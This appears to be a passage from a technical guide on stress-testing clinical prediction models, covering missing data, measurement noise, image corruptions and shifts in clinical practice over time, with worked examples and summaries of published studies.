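Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, give the idea a formal definition. Let X be a patient's true values and Y the outcome. A mask ξ contains a 1 for each value that reaches the record and a 0 for each that does not. The model receives

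X̃ = X ⊙ ξ

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so that missing values become zeros. A missingness shift occurs when the joint distribution of X and Y stays the same between development and use, but the mechanism that produces the mask changes.

The motivating case was a US healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although at least 75.7% of adults in the region had received a dose. Many had been vaccinated elsewhere, and the records did not distinguish "no" from "not known". If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly without any change in the patients.

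Zhou and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor stays the same after the shift if the model receives the mask and the gaps are either completely random or depend only on values that are never missing. The lactate example fails the second condition, because doctors order the test on a suspicion that the record does not contain. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes a more robust method, but it too assumes that patients with the same recorded values and gaps keep the same risk. In the lactate example, that risk fell from 30.8% to 10%.

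Without the mask, a model can do worse than a guess. Zhou and colleagues show this with two inputs that offset each other, and a version with simple numbers goes as follows. Let X₁ and two noise terms, e₁ and e₂, be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1:

X₂ = −3X₁ + e₁

Y = 3X₁ + X₂ + e₂

Substituting the first line into the second gives Y = e₁ + e₂, so always predicting the mean of Y gives an average squared error of 2. A model trained on complete data learns the weights 3 and 1. If X₁ then stops arriving and the software reads it as zero, the model predicts X₂ alone, and its average squared error is 10, five times as large as the error from predicting the mean. Something similar could happen with a drug that slows the heart. A model may learn to treat a normal heart rate as a warning sign in patients who take the drug. If the drug list stops arriving and the software reads the gap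 as "no drugs", the model would treat the same heart rate as reassuring.

Zhou and colleagues also derive corrections for such shifts, which worked on artificial data but not on real intensive-care records. When a model that predicted death within 48 hours was moved from one hospital to another, its AUROC was 0.593 without correction and 0.540 or 0.555 with it. Zhou and colleagues note that the hospitals probably differed in more than missingness, which would violate the method's assumptions.

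### Removing values at random

The basic masking test deletes values at random from the test set at rising rates, such as 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The tester deletes them from the raw input, before any imputation, so that the product handles the gaps as it would on the ward. The imputation constants stay as they were set in development, because they are part of the locked product. The report should give both the share of values deleted and the total share missing. In the lactate example, 74% of patients already have no result, and deleting 30% of the recorded values raises the total missing to about 82%.

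A single random deletion may miss the patients closest to the cut-off, so the tester repeats the test at each deletion rate with, say, 50 different random draws and reports the average and spread of the results. A plot of performance against the deletion rate, with the degradation limit and the performance floor marked, shows how much missing data the model can tolerate. The plot needs separate curves for sensitivity, specificity and calibration.

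Trottet, Doenz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, tested how missing data affects a model that diagnoses illnesses in children. They used data from about 130,000 visits to 92 health facilities in Tanzania and Rwanda. The facilities train the model jointly without sharing patient data. The model has a small network for each input and skips that network when the input is missing. The researchers masked a further 30%, 50% and 70% of the test inputs at random and compared the model with a conventional single network. They measured the AUPRC, which summarises the share of flags that are correct at each level of sensitivity.

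| Inputs masked | Relative AUPRC lead over the conventional network |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 70% | 22% |

These figures compare the model with a rival that was deteriorating quickly, so they don't measure how much performance the model itself lost. Its lead can grow even while its own performance falls. A regulator would need the model's own AUPRC at each rate.

In the same study, a version trained with its inputs always in the same order matched the full model on unmasked data, but its performance collapsed once values were missing. Testing on unmasked data alone would not have revealed this weakness. However, the study masked values at random, and many gaps in these clinics are not random, because the visits come from a decision-support tool that asks for some values only when earlier answers lead to them.

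### Removing groups and removing selectively

Deleting values at random rarely produces the gaps that equipment failures cause. If a tester deletes 30% of values at random, all five results of a blood panel will be missing for about 0.24% of patients (0.3⁵), whereas an analyser breakdown removes all five for every patient. This matters because a model can often make up for one missing result with a related one from the same panel, but not when the whole panel is missing.

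The tester should therefore also delete whole groups of inputs that fail together, such as a laboratory panel or the feed from a bedside monitor. *Before the Clinic* (2025) recommends defining in advance what the software does when a data source is absent. The sepsis alert, for example, could switch to a simpler model or notify the nurse that no score is available. The test should include this fallback.

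Losses of this size do occur. In *SHIFT* (2026), a study of survival prediction in lung cancer, an outside group of US patients lacked 175 of the 197 genomic inputs. Training the model with varying shares of its inputs hidden worked better than filling in the missing values. But the best concordance index was about 0.57, which is too low to be of much use on a scale where, as with the AUROC, 0.5 is chance.

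Removing results at random also preserves doctors' selection of patients. The next table shows three ways of deleting 260 of the 1,300 results in the lactate example. The model has learned risks of 30.8% and 2.7%.

| Change | Patients with a result | True risk if measured | True risk if not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,300 | 30.8% | 2.7% |
| 260 results deleted at random | 1,040 | 30.8% | 4.5% |
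| 200 deleted from sepsis patients, 60 from others | 1,040 | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| 20 deleted from sepsis patients, 240 from others | 1,040 | 36.5% | 3.0% |
| Everyone tested | 5,000 | 10.0% | – |

After random deletion, the model's risk estimates for measured patients are still exactly right. Deleting the same number of results mainly from patients with sepsis makes the estimates badly wrong for both measured and unmeasured patients. Testers should try deleting results mainly from patients with sepsis and mainly from patients without it, because the Bordeaux data show that either pattern can occur. They can select results by outcome, by a recorded sign of severity such as blood pressure, or by value, for example by deleting the highest lactate results.

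Testers cannot reproduce the situation in the last row by deleting data, because it requires filling fields that were empty. To see what happens when every patient gets the medical test, they need data from a ward, hospital or period in which testing was already routine. Language models need a different kind of evaluation, because a fact missing from a clinical note leaves no empty field to detect.

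### A shift after deployment

*Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* (Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a missingness shift that arose in practice rather than in a planned test. The model, CLL-TIM, combines 28 algorithms and 84 variables to predict whether a patient newly diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia will have a serious infection or need treatment within two years. When the team connected it to a Danish hospital record system, several important variables were nearly absent.

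| Variable | Missing in development | Missing in use |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical stage (Binet) | 0% | 72.2% |
| Mutation status of the IGHV gene | 21.1% | 91.1% |
| Chromosome test (FISH) | 0% | 99.5% |
| General fitness (ECOG status) | 0.4% | 100% |

Doctors had recorded most of this information, but not in the structured fields that the software reads.

The model still worked, but less well. The share of its high-risk flags that were correct fell from 72% to 58%, while sensitivity rose from 75% to 79%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 for chance, fell from 0.56 to 0.50. These figures cover only the model's high-confidence predictions, which in use covered 25% of patients. Across all patients, the coefficient was 0.29. Missing data may not explain the whole loss, because the new patients came from two of the original nine hospitals and had more infections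 and treatments.

CLL-TIM could at least score every patient. The standard risk score for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia needs all five of its inputs, and the hospital could have calculated it for only 7 of 1,099 patients.

Agius and colleagues found that correct and incorrect predictions had similar overall shares of missing inputs. They attribute the model's weakness to missing values in key variables such as clinical stage, which had never been missing in development. A plot of performance against the overall deletion rate could have missed this, so the tester should also delete each important variable on its own. Agius and colleagues recommend simulating several kinds of missingness in every validation, and describe removing whole groups of data while developing their own model.

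### Separating missing data from other causes

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models on 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, to detect chronic kidney disease. All five reached an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out patients. Data for 97 patients from a Boston hospital lacked 7 of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian data. On these patients, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58.

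The Boston group included only 23 patients with the disease, so an AUROC near 0.5 could be off by about 0.14 in either direction. That error is too small to explain a fall from 1.00, but it makes the size of the fall uncertain. The country and the type of hospital also changed, and the share of patients with kidney disease dropped from 62.5% to 23.7%. Blood pressure and albumin had to be matched between two record systems, and a mismatch could lower performance without leaving any field empty.

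The strongest reason for doubt is how Eniolade defined the disease in Boston. He calculated it from creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function that was also one of the models' inputs and was available for every patient. A model that used creatinine well should have ranked these patients well even without the seven missing inputs. But the calibration error reached 0.76, about the same as if every patient had been assigned a 100% risk.

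Eniolade presents the comparison as a stress test in which several things change at once, and names missing inputs as one of three causes. One more run could isolate their effect, with the same seven inputs masked in the Indian test patients and everything else unchanged. If the AUROC in that run stayed close to 1.00, something other than missing inputs would have to explain most of the fall in Boston.

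## Testing with measurement noise

A wrong lactate value, unlike an empty field, shows no sign of a problem, so the model treats it as correct. The tester adds errors to the records and reruns the model to measure their effect, which depends as much on the kind of error as on its size.

### Four kinds of error

Let X be a patient's true lactate and X* the value in the record. A simple equation links them:

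X* = a + bX + e

Here a is a constant shift, b scales the true value, and e is a random error that averages zero. A perfect analyser has a = 0, b = 1 and e = 0 for every measurement.

*Random error*, the e term, makes two readings of the same blood sample differ slightly, in either direction. *Systematic bias* means that a is not 0 or b is not 1. An analyser that reads 0.3 mmol/L too high for everyone has a = 0.3, and one that reads 10% too high has b = 1.1.

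*Differences between devices or procedures* arise when a, b or the spread of e changes from one analyser, ward or hospital to another. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists several sources of these differences, including assay kits from different manufacturers, the timing of a blood pressure reading, and the experience of the clinician who judges a finding. It also lists biological variation within the patient, which a better device would not remove.

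*Gross faults*, such as a slipped oximeter, a swapped blood sample or a result in the wrong units, are far larger than a working device's usual error. A lactate of 2 mmol/L equals about 18 mg/dL. If a laboratory switches to mg/dL and the software isn't updated, this nearly normal result is read as 18 mmol/L, which suggests severe shock. This fault fits the equation, with b = 9, but gradually increasing e would not reveal it.

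A common summary of random error is reliability:

Reliability = variance of the true values / variance of the observed values

A reliability of 0.8 means that a fifth of the variation in the recorded values is error.

### What each error does to the sepsis alert

The invented sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%. Suppose its scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in patients with and without sepsis, and take that standard deviation as the unit. The cut-off then lies 0.84 above the average score of patients without sepsis and 1.04 below the average of those with it, so the two averages are 1.88 apart. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution below z,

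AUROC = Φ(1.88 / √2) = 0.91

Random error that reduces the scores' reliability to 0.8 within each group raises the standard deviation from 1 to √(1/0.8) = 1.12 and leaves the averages and the cut-off unchanged. Sensitivity becomes Φ(1.04/1.12) = 82% and specificity Φ(0.84/1.12) = 77%. If a systematic bias instead lowers every score by 0.3, sensitivity becomes Φ(1.04 − 0.3) = 77% and specificity Φ(0.84 + 0.3) = 87%.

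| Condition | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sepsis patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added error | 0.91 | 85% | 80% | 75 | 900 |
| Random error, reliability 0.8 | 0.88 | 82% | 77% | about 90 | about 1,015 |
| Every score 0.3 lower | 0.91 | 77% | 87% | about 115 | about 570 |

The bias leaves the AUROC at 0.91 because it doesn't change the order of the scores, yet the alert misses about 40 more patients with sepsis. With a degradation limit of 5 points and a floor of 80% for sensitivity, the alert passes under the random error and fails under the bias. A tester who looked only at the AUROC would wrongly conclude that the random error is the worse fault.

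Random error also changes more patients' flags than the totals in the table show, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. If the hospital measured every patient twice with this much error, about 15% would be flagged on only one of the two measurements.

The example adds the error directly to the score, as if the model had only one input. In a regression with several inputs, shifting one input by a changes the score by a times that input's weight. A drop of 0.3 would therefore require a large bias in an important input, or smaller biases in several inputs that all change the score in the same direction.

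### When development and use differ

*How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability and transportability* (Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) derives how the AUROC of a logistic regression depends on measurement error. Its example is a model for suspected deep vein thrombosis that uses D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting. If the error is the same in patients with and without the disease, noisier measurement lowers the expected AUROC, and a constant error does not change it.

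That condition can fail once a model is in use. A doctor who knows that a model uses body weight may weigh the patients who cause concern and ask the others what they weigh. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and shows that such uneven error can raise or lower the AUROC.

They simulated 432 combinations of measurement error, each with 2,000 patients for development and 2,000 for validation, and repeated each validation 10,000 times. Models performed consistently when both groups had the same amount of error, however noisy the measurements were. The main result was that calibration worsened when the error differed between the groups.

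| Measurement in the new patients (one-input model) | AUROC in development | AUROC in new patients | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise than in development | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 |
| Equally precise | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| More precise than in development | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 |

Predicted risks are too extreme when the calibration slope is below 1 and too close to the average when it is above 1. Half of the simulated patients had the outcome. In such a group, a slope of 0.38 means that patients with a predicted risk of 88% have an actual risk of about 68%.

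If a hospital buys more precise analysers, a model can rank patients better but give less accurate probabilities. Adding noise to the test data won't reveal this, so the tester also needs some records with more precise measurements, such as averages of repeated readings.

These effects are large, partly because the model had a single input. Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) looked for them in real data in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*. They took four models and three groups of patients, and in nine cases swapped one way of measuring an input for another. The patients stayed the same, so only the new measurement could explain the change in performance.

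One model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers had capped the diameter of the tumour's largest solid part at 50 mm, a step that a hospital could easily forget. In data on 5,914 women, omitting the cap lowered the calibration slope to 0.71 and made the predicted risks too high on average, but it lowered the AUROC by only 0.009. No swap changed the AUROC by as much as 0.01 in either of the two large groups of patients.

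The biggest effect was on a model of early pregnancy. When the researchers developed it on hormone levels in blood and applied it to levels in urine, the slope fell to 0.50 and the AUROC fell by 0.08. This group had only 75 patients, and the 95% interval for the slope ran from 0.22 to 0.91. Switching between two laboratory kits in the same group made almost no difference, though there were too few data to rule out an effect.

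All of this evidence comes from logistic regressions that predict a yes/no outcome. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* extends the question to models that predict the time until an event and to the point when a hospital starts using a model. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) concludes that models may transfer to new patients but not to new measurement practices. It recommends comparing hospitals whose monitoring differs in known ways to learn which differences matter most.

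### Laboratory values and vital signs

For numbers in a record, the tester can simulate measurement errors using each device's published tolerance, but first has to check what that tolerance means. If a lactate analyser's "±0.4 mmol/L" covers 95% of readings, the standard deviation of the error is 0.4/1.96, or about 0.2. If it means one standard deviation, the standard deviation is 0.4, about twice as large. The tester then adds a random error to every reading, reruns the locked model at its usual cut-off, and repeats this with new errors, as in the masking test.

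Drawing a separate error for every reading makes the test too easy. A badly calibrated analyser shifts all its readings in the same direction, so the tester should also draw one bias per device and add it to every reading from that device. The difference is large for a model that averages readings over time, because averaging 24 hourly readings cuts independent random error to about a fifth but leaves a shared bias unchanged.

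The test records already contain measurement errors, and the variances of independent errors add. To raise the standard deviation of the error from 0.2 to 0.3, the tester therefore adds noise with a standard deviation of √(0.3² − 0.2²) ≈ 0.22. Adding the full 0.3 would count the existing error twice and make the model look worse than it is.

Gross faults need a separate run, in which the tester converts some results to the wrong units or replaces some oxygen readings with falsely low ones. The tester should report how many of these faults the software catches. A simple range check would catch a body temperature of 98.6 °C, but it might miss a lactate wrongly recorded as 18 mmol/L, because a dying patient can have a level that high.

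Some measurement faults improve a headline metric such as sensitivity. The sepsis alert's test plan sets the expected rate of falsely low oximeter readings at 3%. Suppose each patient has one reading and a falsely low value always triggers a flag. Then 108 of the 3,600 previously unflagged patients without sepsis would get a false alarm. About two of the 75 missed patients with sepsis would also be flagged, though for the wrong reason, and sensitivity would rise slightly.

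### Heart traces and other signals

Noise in a signal varies in shape as well as size. An electrode that shifts on the skin produces bumps that can look like heartbeats. Computer-generated hiss lacks these bumps, so testers use recordings of real noise, a method that dates from the 1980s. The best-known collection is the *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database* on PhysioNet, a public archive of medical signals.

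PhysioNet describes three half-hour recordings that contain only noise. To make them, physically active volunteers wore ordinary heart recorders with the electrodes on their limbs, where the heart's signal did not show up. One recording contains mostly slow drift of the baseline, another mostly muscle activity, and the third mostly electrode movement. Electrode movement causes the most trouble because it can imitate extra heartbeats and is hard to remove with simple filters.

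The creators added the electrode noise to two clean heart traces at six strengths. They measured strength by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

PhysioNet lists signal-to-noise ratios of 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 and −6 dB. At 24 dB the signal has about 250 times the power of the noise, at 0 dB they are equal, and at −6 dB the noise has about four times the power of the signal. The underlying heartbeats are the same at every level, so the original expert labels remain correct and any new mistake comes from the noise.

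Two clean traces are far too few to approve a device, so a manufacturer would add the noise recordings to its own test traces. To reach a chosen ratio, it multiplies the noise by

k = √(signal power / (noise power × 10^(SNR/10)))

Noise from decades-old recorders may also differ from that of a watch or a chest patch. A manufacturer can measure its own device's noise by recording healthy volunteers, lining up each person's heartbeats, and subtracting the median beat from the trace. The remainder is mostly noise, which the tester can add to other traces.

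### Images

For images, the tester applies graded changes in brightness, contrast, blur, rotation and noise. The right changes depend on how staff make the image. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) chose them separately for 12 public sets of medical images. Pathology slides get air bubbles and stain deposits, ultrasound images get speckle, and skin photographs get dark corners and printed characters. Each change comes in five strengths.

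Benchmarks like *MNIST-C* (2019), a set of altered handwritten digits, are a good source of alterations but a poor source of severity levels. Each alteration was tuned until it hurt the models' performance, then checked by eye to confirm that a person could still read the digit. The readability check is worth keeping in medicine, because an image in which no radiologist could see the tumour only tests the input-quality filter. But the tuning guarantees a loss of performance whether or not such images ever occur in a hospital.

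Even so, the comparison between models is informative. The figures below are averages over the 12 sets. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, altered | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 |
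| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 |

A buyer who compared the models only on clean images would choose DenseNet121, which scores a point higher than ViT-B/16 on those images but almost 13 points lower on altered ones.

In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) randomly altered each image in a set of bowel tissue slides, within a set range, and measured the share of alterations that left the model's answer correct. A small network, ResNet-18, was right on 91% of clean images, but its share was 66% under out-of-focus blur and 40% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images and scored 72% under out-of-focus blur, but did no better under motion blur. This share predicts the error rate in clinical use only if the random alterations are as strong and as frequent as the real ones.

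*Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) extends these tests to newer models that process both images and text. It applies seven alterations at five strengths to mammograms, chest X-rays and other images.

Accuracy figures like these can hide the fault seen in the sepsis example, where all scores shift relative to a fixed cut-off. Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) looked directly for this shift in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*. They trained four types of network to detect disease on chest X-rays and tested them on held-out images from the same collection and on images from another one. They kept the cut-off fixed while changing the images' gamma (which brightens or darkens the mid-tones), contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur in steps.

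In most cases, the true and false positive rates changed while the AUROC barely did. The size of the effect varied by disease, and the tests also showed differences between patient groups, for example for Black patients. Testers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each disease and patient group, at the cut-off used in the shipped product.

The networks based on transformers, a newer design that includes ViT, performed more consistently than the older convolutional ones. Much of that advantage disappeared when Islam and colleagues skipped ViT's initial training on everyday photographs.

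### The bone-age model

Doctors estimate how mature a child's skeleton is from an X-ray of the hand, and compare this bone age with the child's real age. A model from the company 16Bit won a 2017 competition for estimating bone age. Researchers at the University of Maryland later tested it on 1,425 images from the competition and 1,202 from a collection that was new to the model. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) reports that the model was about equally accurate on both, so it passed the usual external check.

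Then the researchers altered the images. Turning them upside down raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months and lowered the average predicted age from 135.2 to 97.8 months. Errors large enough to change the diagnosis became 30% more common.

A 16Bit representative asked how often such images occur in practice. The presenter, Samantha Santomartino, conceded that some alterations were extreme, but said that rotated and overexposed images were not unusual and that milder changes also led to errors. The objection is fair, because software can detect an upside-down hand and rotate it, and a radiographer would probably notice it first. *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*, a summary of the full 2024 study, adds that the researchers did not check the quality of every altered image, which a clinic would do.

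According to the same summary, 15 of 21 alterations changed the average error significantly. With more than a thousand images in each set, even a harmless change can be statistically significant. A limit in months, set in advance, would have shown which of the 15 matter. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, recommend image quality control and supervision by a doctor. They note that the version they tested is no longer publicly available, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on it.

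In *Iterations on a Classic*, Horst, Erickson and Faghani (2024) built a new bone-age model to fix the problem. Its average error was 5.6 months on test images altered in the same ways as the training images, so the result doesn't show how well the model handles other alterations. They also give no error for unaltered images, so readers can't calculate how much the alterations reduced accuracy.

Di Salvo and colleagues measured how much this kind of overlap can inflate a model's test results. Training a network on altered images raised its AUROC on altered test images by 9.2 points when training and testing used the same alterations, but by only 4.0 points when the test alterations came from a family left out of training, such as blur. A manufacturer can guard against this inflation by withholding at least one family of alterations from its developers until the final test.

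### Repeatability, reproducibility and phantoms

Published tolerances may not match a hospital's own devices, so the best error figures come from measuring the same thing twice. Repeatability is how closely the readings agree when the patient, device and operator stay the same and little time passes. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the device, operator or laboratory changes. From n pairs of readings with differences d, the standard deviation of the error is

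s = √(Σd² / 2n)

Suppose a laboratory measures blood samples from 40 patients twice on one analyser and finds a repeatability error of 0.2 mmol/L. If the patients' true values have a standard deviation of 1.0 mmol/L, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.2²) = 0.96. The laboratory then spreads the samples over several analysers, and differences between the analysers add an error of 0.4 mmol/L. Reliability falls to 1/(1 + 0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.83. A tester who knew only the repeatability error would add far too little noise.

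Reliability also depends on how much the true values vary among patients. On a ward where true lactate varies half as much, the same analysers would have a reliability of only 0.56. The tester should therefore use the same error size when moving from one hospital to another, but recalculate the reliability there.

Running the whole model on both readings of each pair shows the share of patients whose flag changes, a result clinicians can easily understand. Paired readings are harder to collect with images, because a second CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation. Hospitals instead scan phantoms, objects with known contents, such as a plastic block with inserts of known size and density. The block stays the same, so any difference between two scanners' images comes from the scanners or their settings. A phantom has no real anatomy, so a tumour detector's response to it may be meaningless.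 Phantoms are more useful for measuring each scanner's blur and noise, which the tester can then apply to images of patients.

If the software outputs a measurement, such as bone age, its repeatability also needs testing. The FDA draft refers manufacturers of imaging devices to separate guidance on the technical performance of quantitative imaging.

Retraining can also change a model's measurements, even if the old and new versions both pass their accuracy tests. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, imagines two thermometers that use trained models. Each passes its accuracy tests, but they disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature. An ordinary robustness test cannot reveal this disagreement because it only changes the input to one fixed model. If an update changed a bone-age model in this way, a child seen before and after the update might seem to have grown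 unusually fast. The manufacturer can check for this by running both versions on the same images and plotting the difference between their estimates against age.

### Checking that the noise is realistic

Synthetic noise is useful only if it resembles real noise, and *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* showed that imitations can mislead. The most direct check uses a good and a bad recording from the same patient, such as an arterial blood sample and a finger oximeter reading taken at the same moment. The tester adds synthetic noise to the good recording and compares the result with the bad one.

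For this comparison, the tester should check the average size of the errors and also whether they grow with the true value, come in runs, or are worse in some patients. A slipped oximeter, for example, can give wrong readings for an hour. Noise that changes at random every minute could have the same average size, but a model that smooths its inputs would remove most of it.

The tester can also train a simple classifier to tell real noisy recordings from synthetic ones. An AUROC near 0.5 on new recordings means the classifier found no difference, although a better one might. A higher AUROC means the two differ, though perhaps not in a way that affects the medical model. To check, the tester can run the medical model on both sets. If sensitivity falls by 3 points with synthetic noise and by 8 points with real noise of the same measured strength, the synthetic test is too easy, and the tester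 should judge the model on the real recordings.

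## Testing against changes in clinical practice

A change in clinical practice can alter many inputs at once, and often the outcomes as well, whereas a slipped oximeter corrupts one input. Old records show how earlier changes affected the data, so the main test is to train a model on data up to one date and score it on patients from later dates.

### What changes over time

| Change | Example | Effect on the data |
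|---|---|---|
| Test ordering | A guideline makes lactate tests routine for suspected sepsis | Fields fill up for patients who used to have no result |
| Treatment | Staff give antibiotics earlier | Fewer patients with the same early signs become severely ill |
| Disease definition | In 2016, sepsis criteria moved from signs of inflammation to a score of organ failure | The same patient can count as a case under one definition but not the other |
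| Coding system | US hospitals replaced ICD-9 diagnosis codes with ICD-10 in 2015 | Old codes stop arriving and new ones appear |
| Record software | A Boston hospital replaced its intensive-care system in 2008 | Heart rate arrives under a new item number |
| Patient mix | Patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals became older between 2003 and 2012 | More patients belong to groups the model rarely saw |
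| Outbreak | COVID-19 lockdowns reduced routine emergencies | The remaining patients differ from the usual ones |

A hospital knows in advance when it will switch software and can prepare. Patient mix usually changes too slowly for ward staff to notice, and outbreaks start with little warning.

### Inputs, outcomes and the link between them

A common way to classify these changes is by which probabilities they alter. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) describes three types, using X for the inputs and Y for the outcome.

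| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), how often each combination of inputs occurs | P(Y given X) | The hospital admits more elderly patients |
| Prior shift | P(Y), how often the outcome occurs | P(X given Y) | Sepsis becomes rarer but looks the same |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X), the risk for given inputs | P(X) | Earlier antibiotics lower the risk of patients with the same vital signs |

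Suppose sepsis falls from 10% to 5% of admissions in a pure prior shift. The invented sepsis alert keeps its sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 80%, but the share of its flags that are correct drops from 32% to 18%. Its predicted risks also become too high, because every patient's odds shrink by the same factor:

New odds = old odds × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.10 / 0.90)

A patient whose risk used to be 30% now has a risk of 17%, but the model still predicts 30%.

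Outcomes can take months to arrive, and testers can detect only some shifts without them. They can detect a covariate shift from the inputs alone. A prior shift also changes the inputs, so the alert would flag about 23% of patients instead of 26.5%, but an influx of healthier patients could produce the same drop. Testers can't detect a pure concept shift without outcomes, because the model receives the same inputs as before and gives the same scores.

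### Measuring a shift with dashi

The dashi program measures how far the data from two periods differ. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q) / 2, it calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance:

Distance = √(½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M))

Here KL(P, M) is the sum of p × log₂(p / m) over all possible values. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It is 0.04 if the share of patients with a lactate test rises from 26% to 30%, and 0.73 if the hospital starts testing everyone and the share rises from 26% to 100%.

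The program plots each month or year as a point, with similar periods close together, so a sudden change appears as a jump and a seasonal pattern as a loop. When outcomes are available, it can also compare periods separately for patients with and without the disease. Fernández-Narro and colleagues tried this on 96,000 artificial records of pregnant women, in which staff often miscoded gestational diabetes during the first two years. The plots showed many supposed cases with low fasting glucose, and these cases disappeared once the coding improved.

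A second part of dashi trains a model on each period and tests it on all the others. The researchers applied it to 2.57 million emergency calls from the Valencia region of Spain, using dispatchers' notes to predict which callers were in immediate danger of death. The data changed abruptly at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and storage system, and models trained only on the earliest calls did worst overall. All the models did unusually well on calls from 2020. The researchers attribute this to the lockdown, which removed many injuries and routine cases and left a simpler mix of calls. A tester who saw only the 2020 result might mistake this for an improvement in the models.

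dashi trains its own models, so its results show how well patterns from one period carry over to another, not how a manufacturer's locked model will perform. A large distance between two periods may also be harmless if the model barely uses the input that changed.

### Replaying history with EMDOT

Researchers rarely test their models on later periods. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, checked the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health and found none that did. They propose a procedure called EMDOT (Evaluation on Medical Datasets Over Time), with free software to run it:

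1. Divide the records into periods, such as years or months.
2. Choose a simulated deployment date, for example the end of year 6.
3. Select the training data. All-history training uses every period up to that date, and sliding-window training uses only the most recent ones, in this study the last four.
4. Split the patients from those periods at random into groups for training, tuning and testing, and train the model.
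5. Score the model on the held-out patients from year 6 and on all patients from years 7, 8, 9 and so on. By year 8, the model is two years old.
6. Move the deployment date forward by one period and repeat.

Zhou and colleagues also trained models on a random sample of the full history that was the same size as the window. This separates the benefit of recent data from the benefit of having more patients.

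For comparison, they trained a model on a random split of all years. Its training data included patients from every test year, which is impossible in real use. Its AUROC was mostly higher than that of any model a hospital could have had at the time.

The better choice of training data depended on the dataset.

| Data | Better training data as models aged |
|---|---|
| US breast and lung cancer registries | All history, most clearly at 8 to 22 years |
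| US colon cancer registry | Little difference |
| National COVID-19 cases | Last four months |
| COVID-19 patients of one Pennsylvania provider | All history |
| Intensive care, liver transplant candidates, chest X-rays | All history |

The national COVID-19 dataset had 941,140 patients and few inputs, so four months of data were enough to train a model, and the model performed better because those data were recent. In the smaller datasets, training on all past data seems to have worked better mainly because it used more patients.

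The cancer registry data show another advantage of training on a long history. In 1988 the registries introduced new codes for how far a tumour had spread, and the AUROC for predicting five-year survival rose. After the registries dropped those codes in 2003, many models lost much of that gain. For lung cancer, the AUROC dropped sharply for sliding-window models trained only on data from 1988 onwards. All-history models trained after 1988, which had also learned from patients without the codes, avoided the drop.

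The random split also favoured more complex models. For lung cancer, a developer using it would have chosen a neural network (AUROC 0.898) over logistic regression (0.894), but logistic regression performed better once the models were four years old.

EMDOT trains a new model for every simulated date, so it tests a way of building models rather than the product itself. The manufacturer should therefore also withhold the most recent months of data from development and test the locked model on that data.

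### A change of record software

In Zhou and colleagues' data, coding changes caused some of the sharpest drops. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) studied a larger administrative change at a Boston hospital in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*. They used 21,877 intensive-care stays from 2001 to 2012 and predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record software, and every measurement got a new item number. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. After the change, a model trained on the old numbers would receive no values for its usual inputs.

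The researchers retrained four types of model every year on all earlier data and tested them on the following year. They then used expert knowledge to group the 181 items into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate items fed the same input, and repeated the training and testing. The table gives the largest drop in AUROC from the first test year.

| Model | Original items | Grouped by meaning |
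|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
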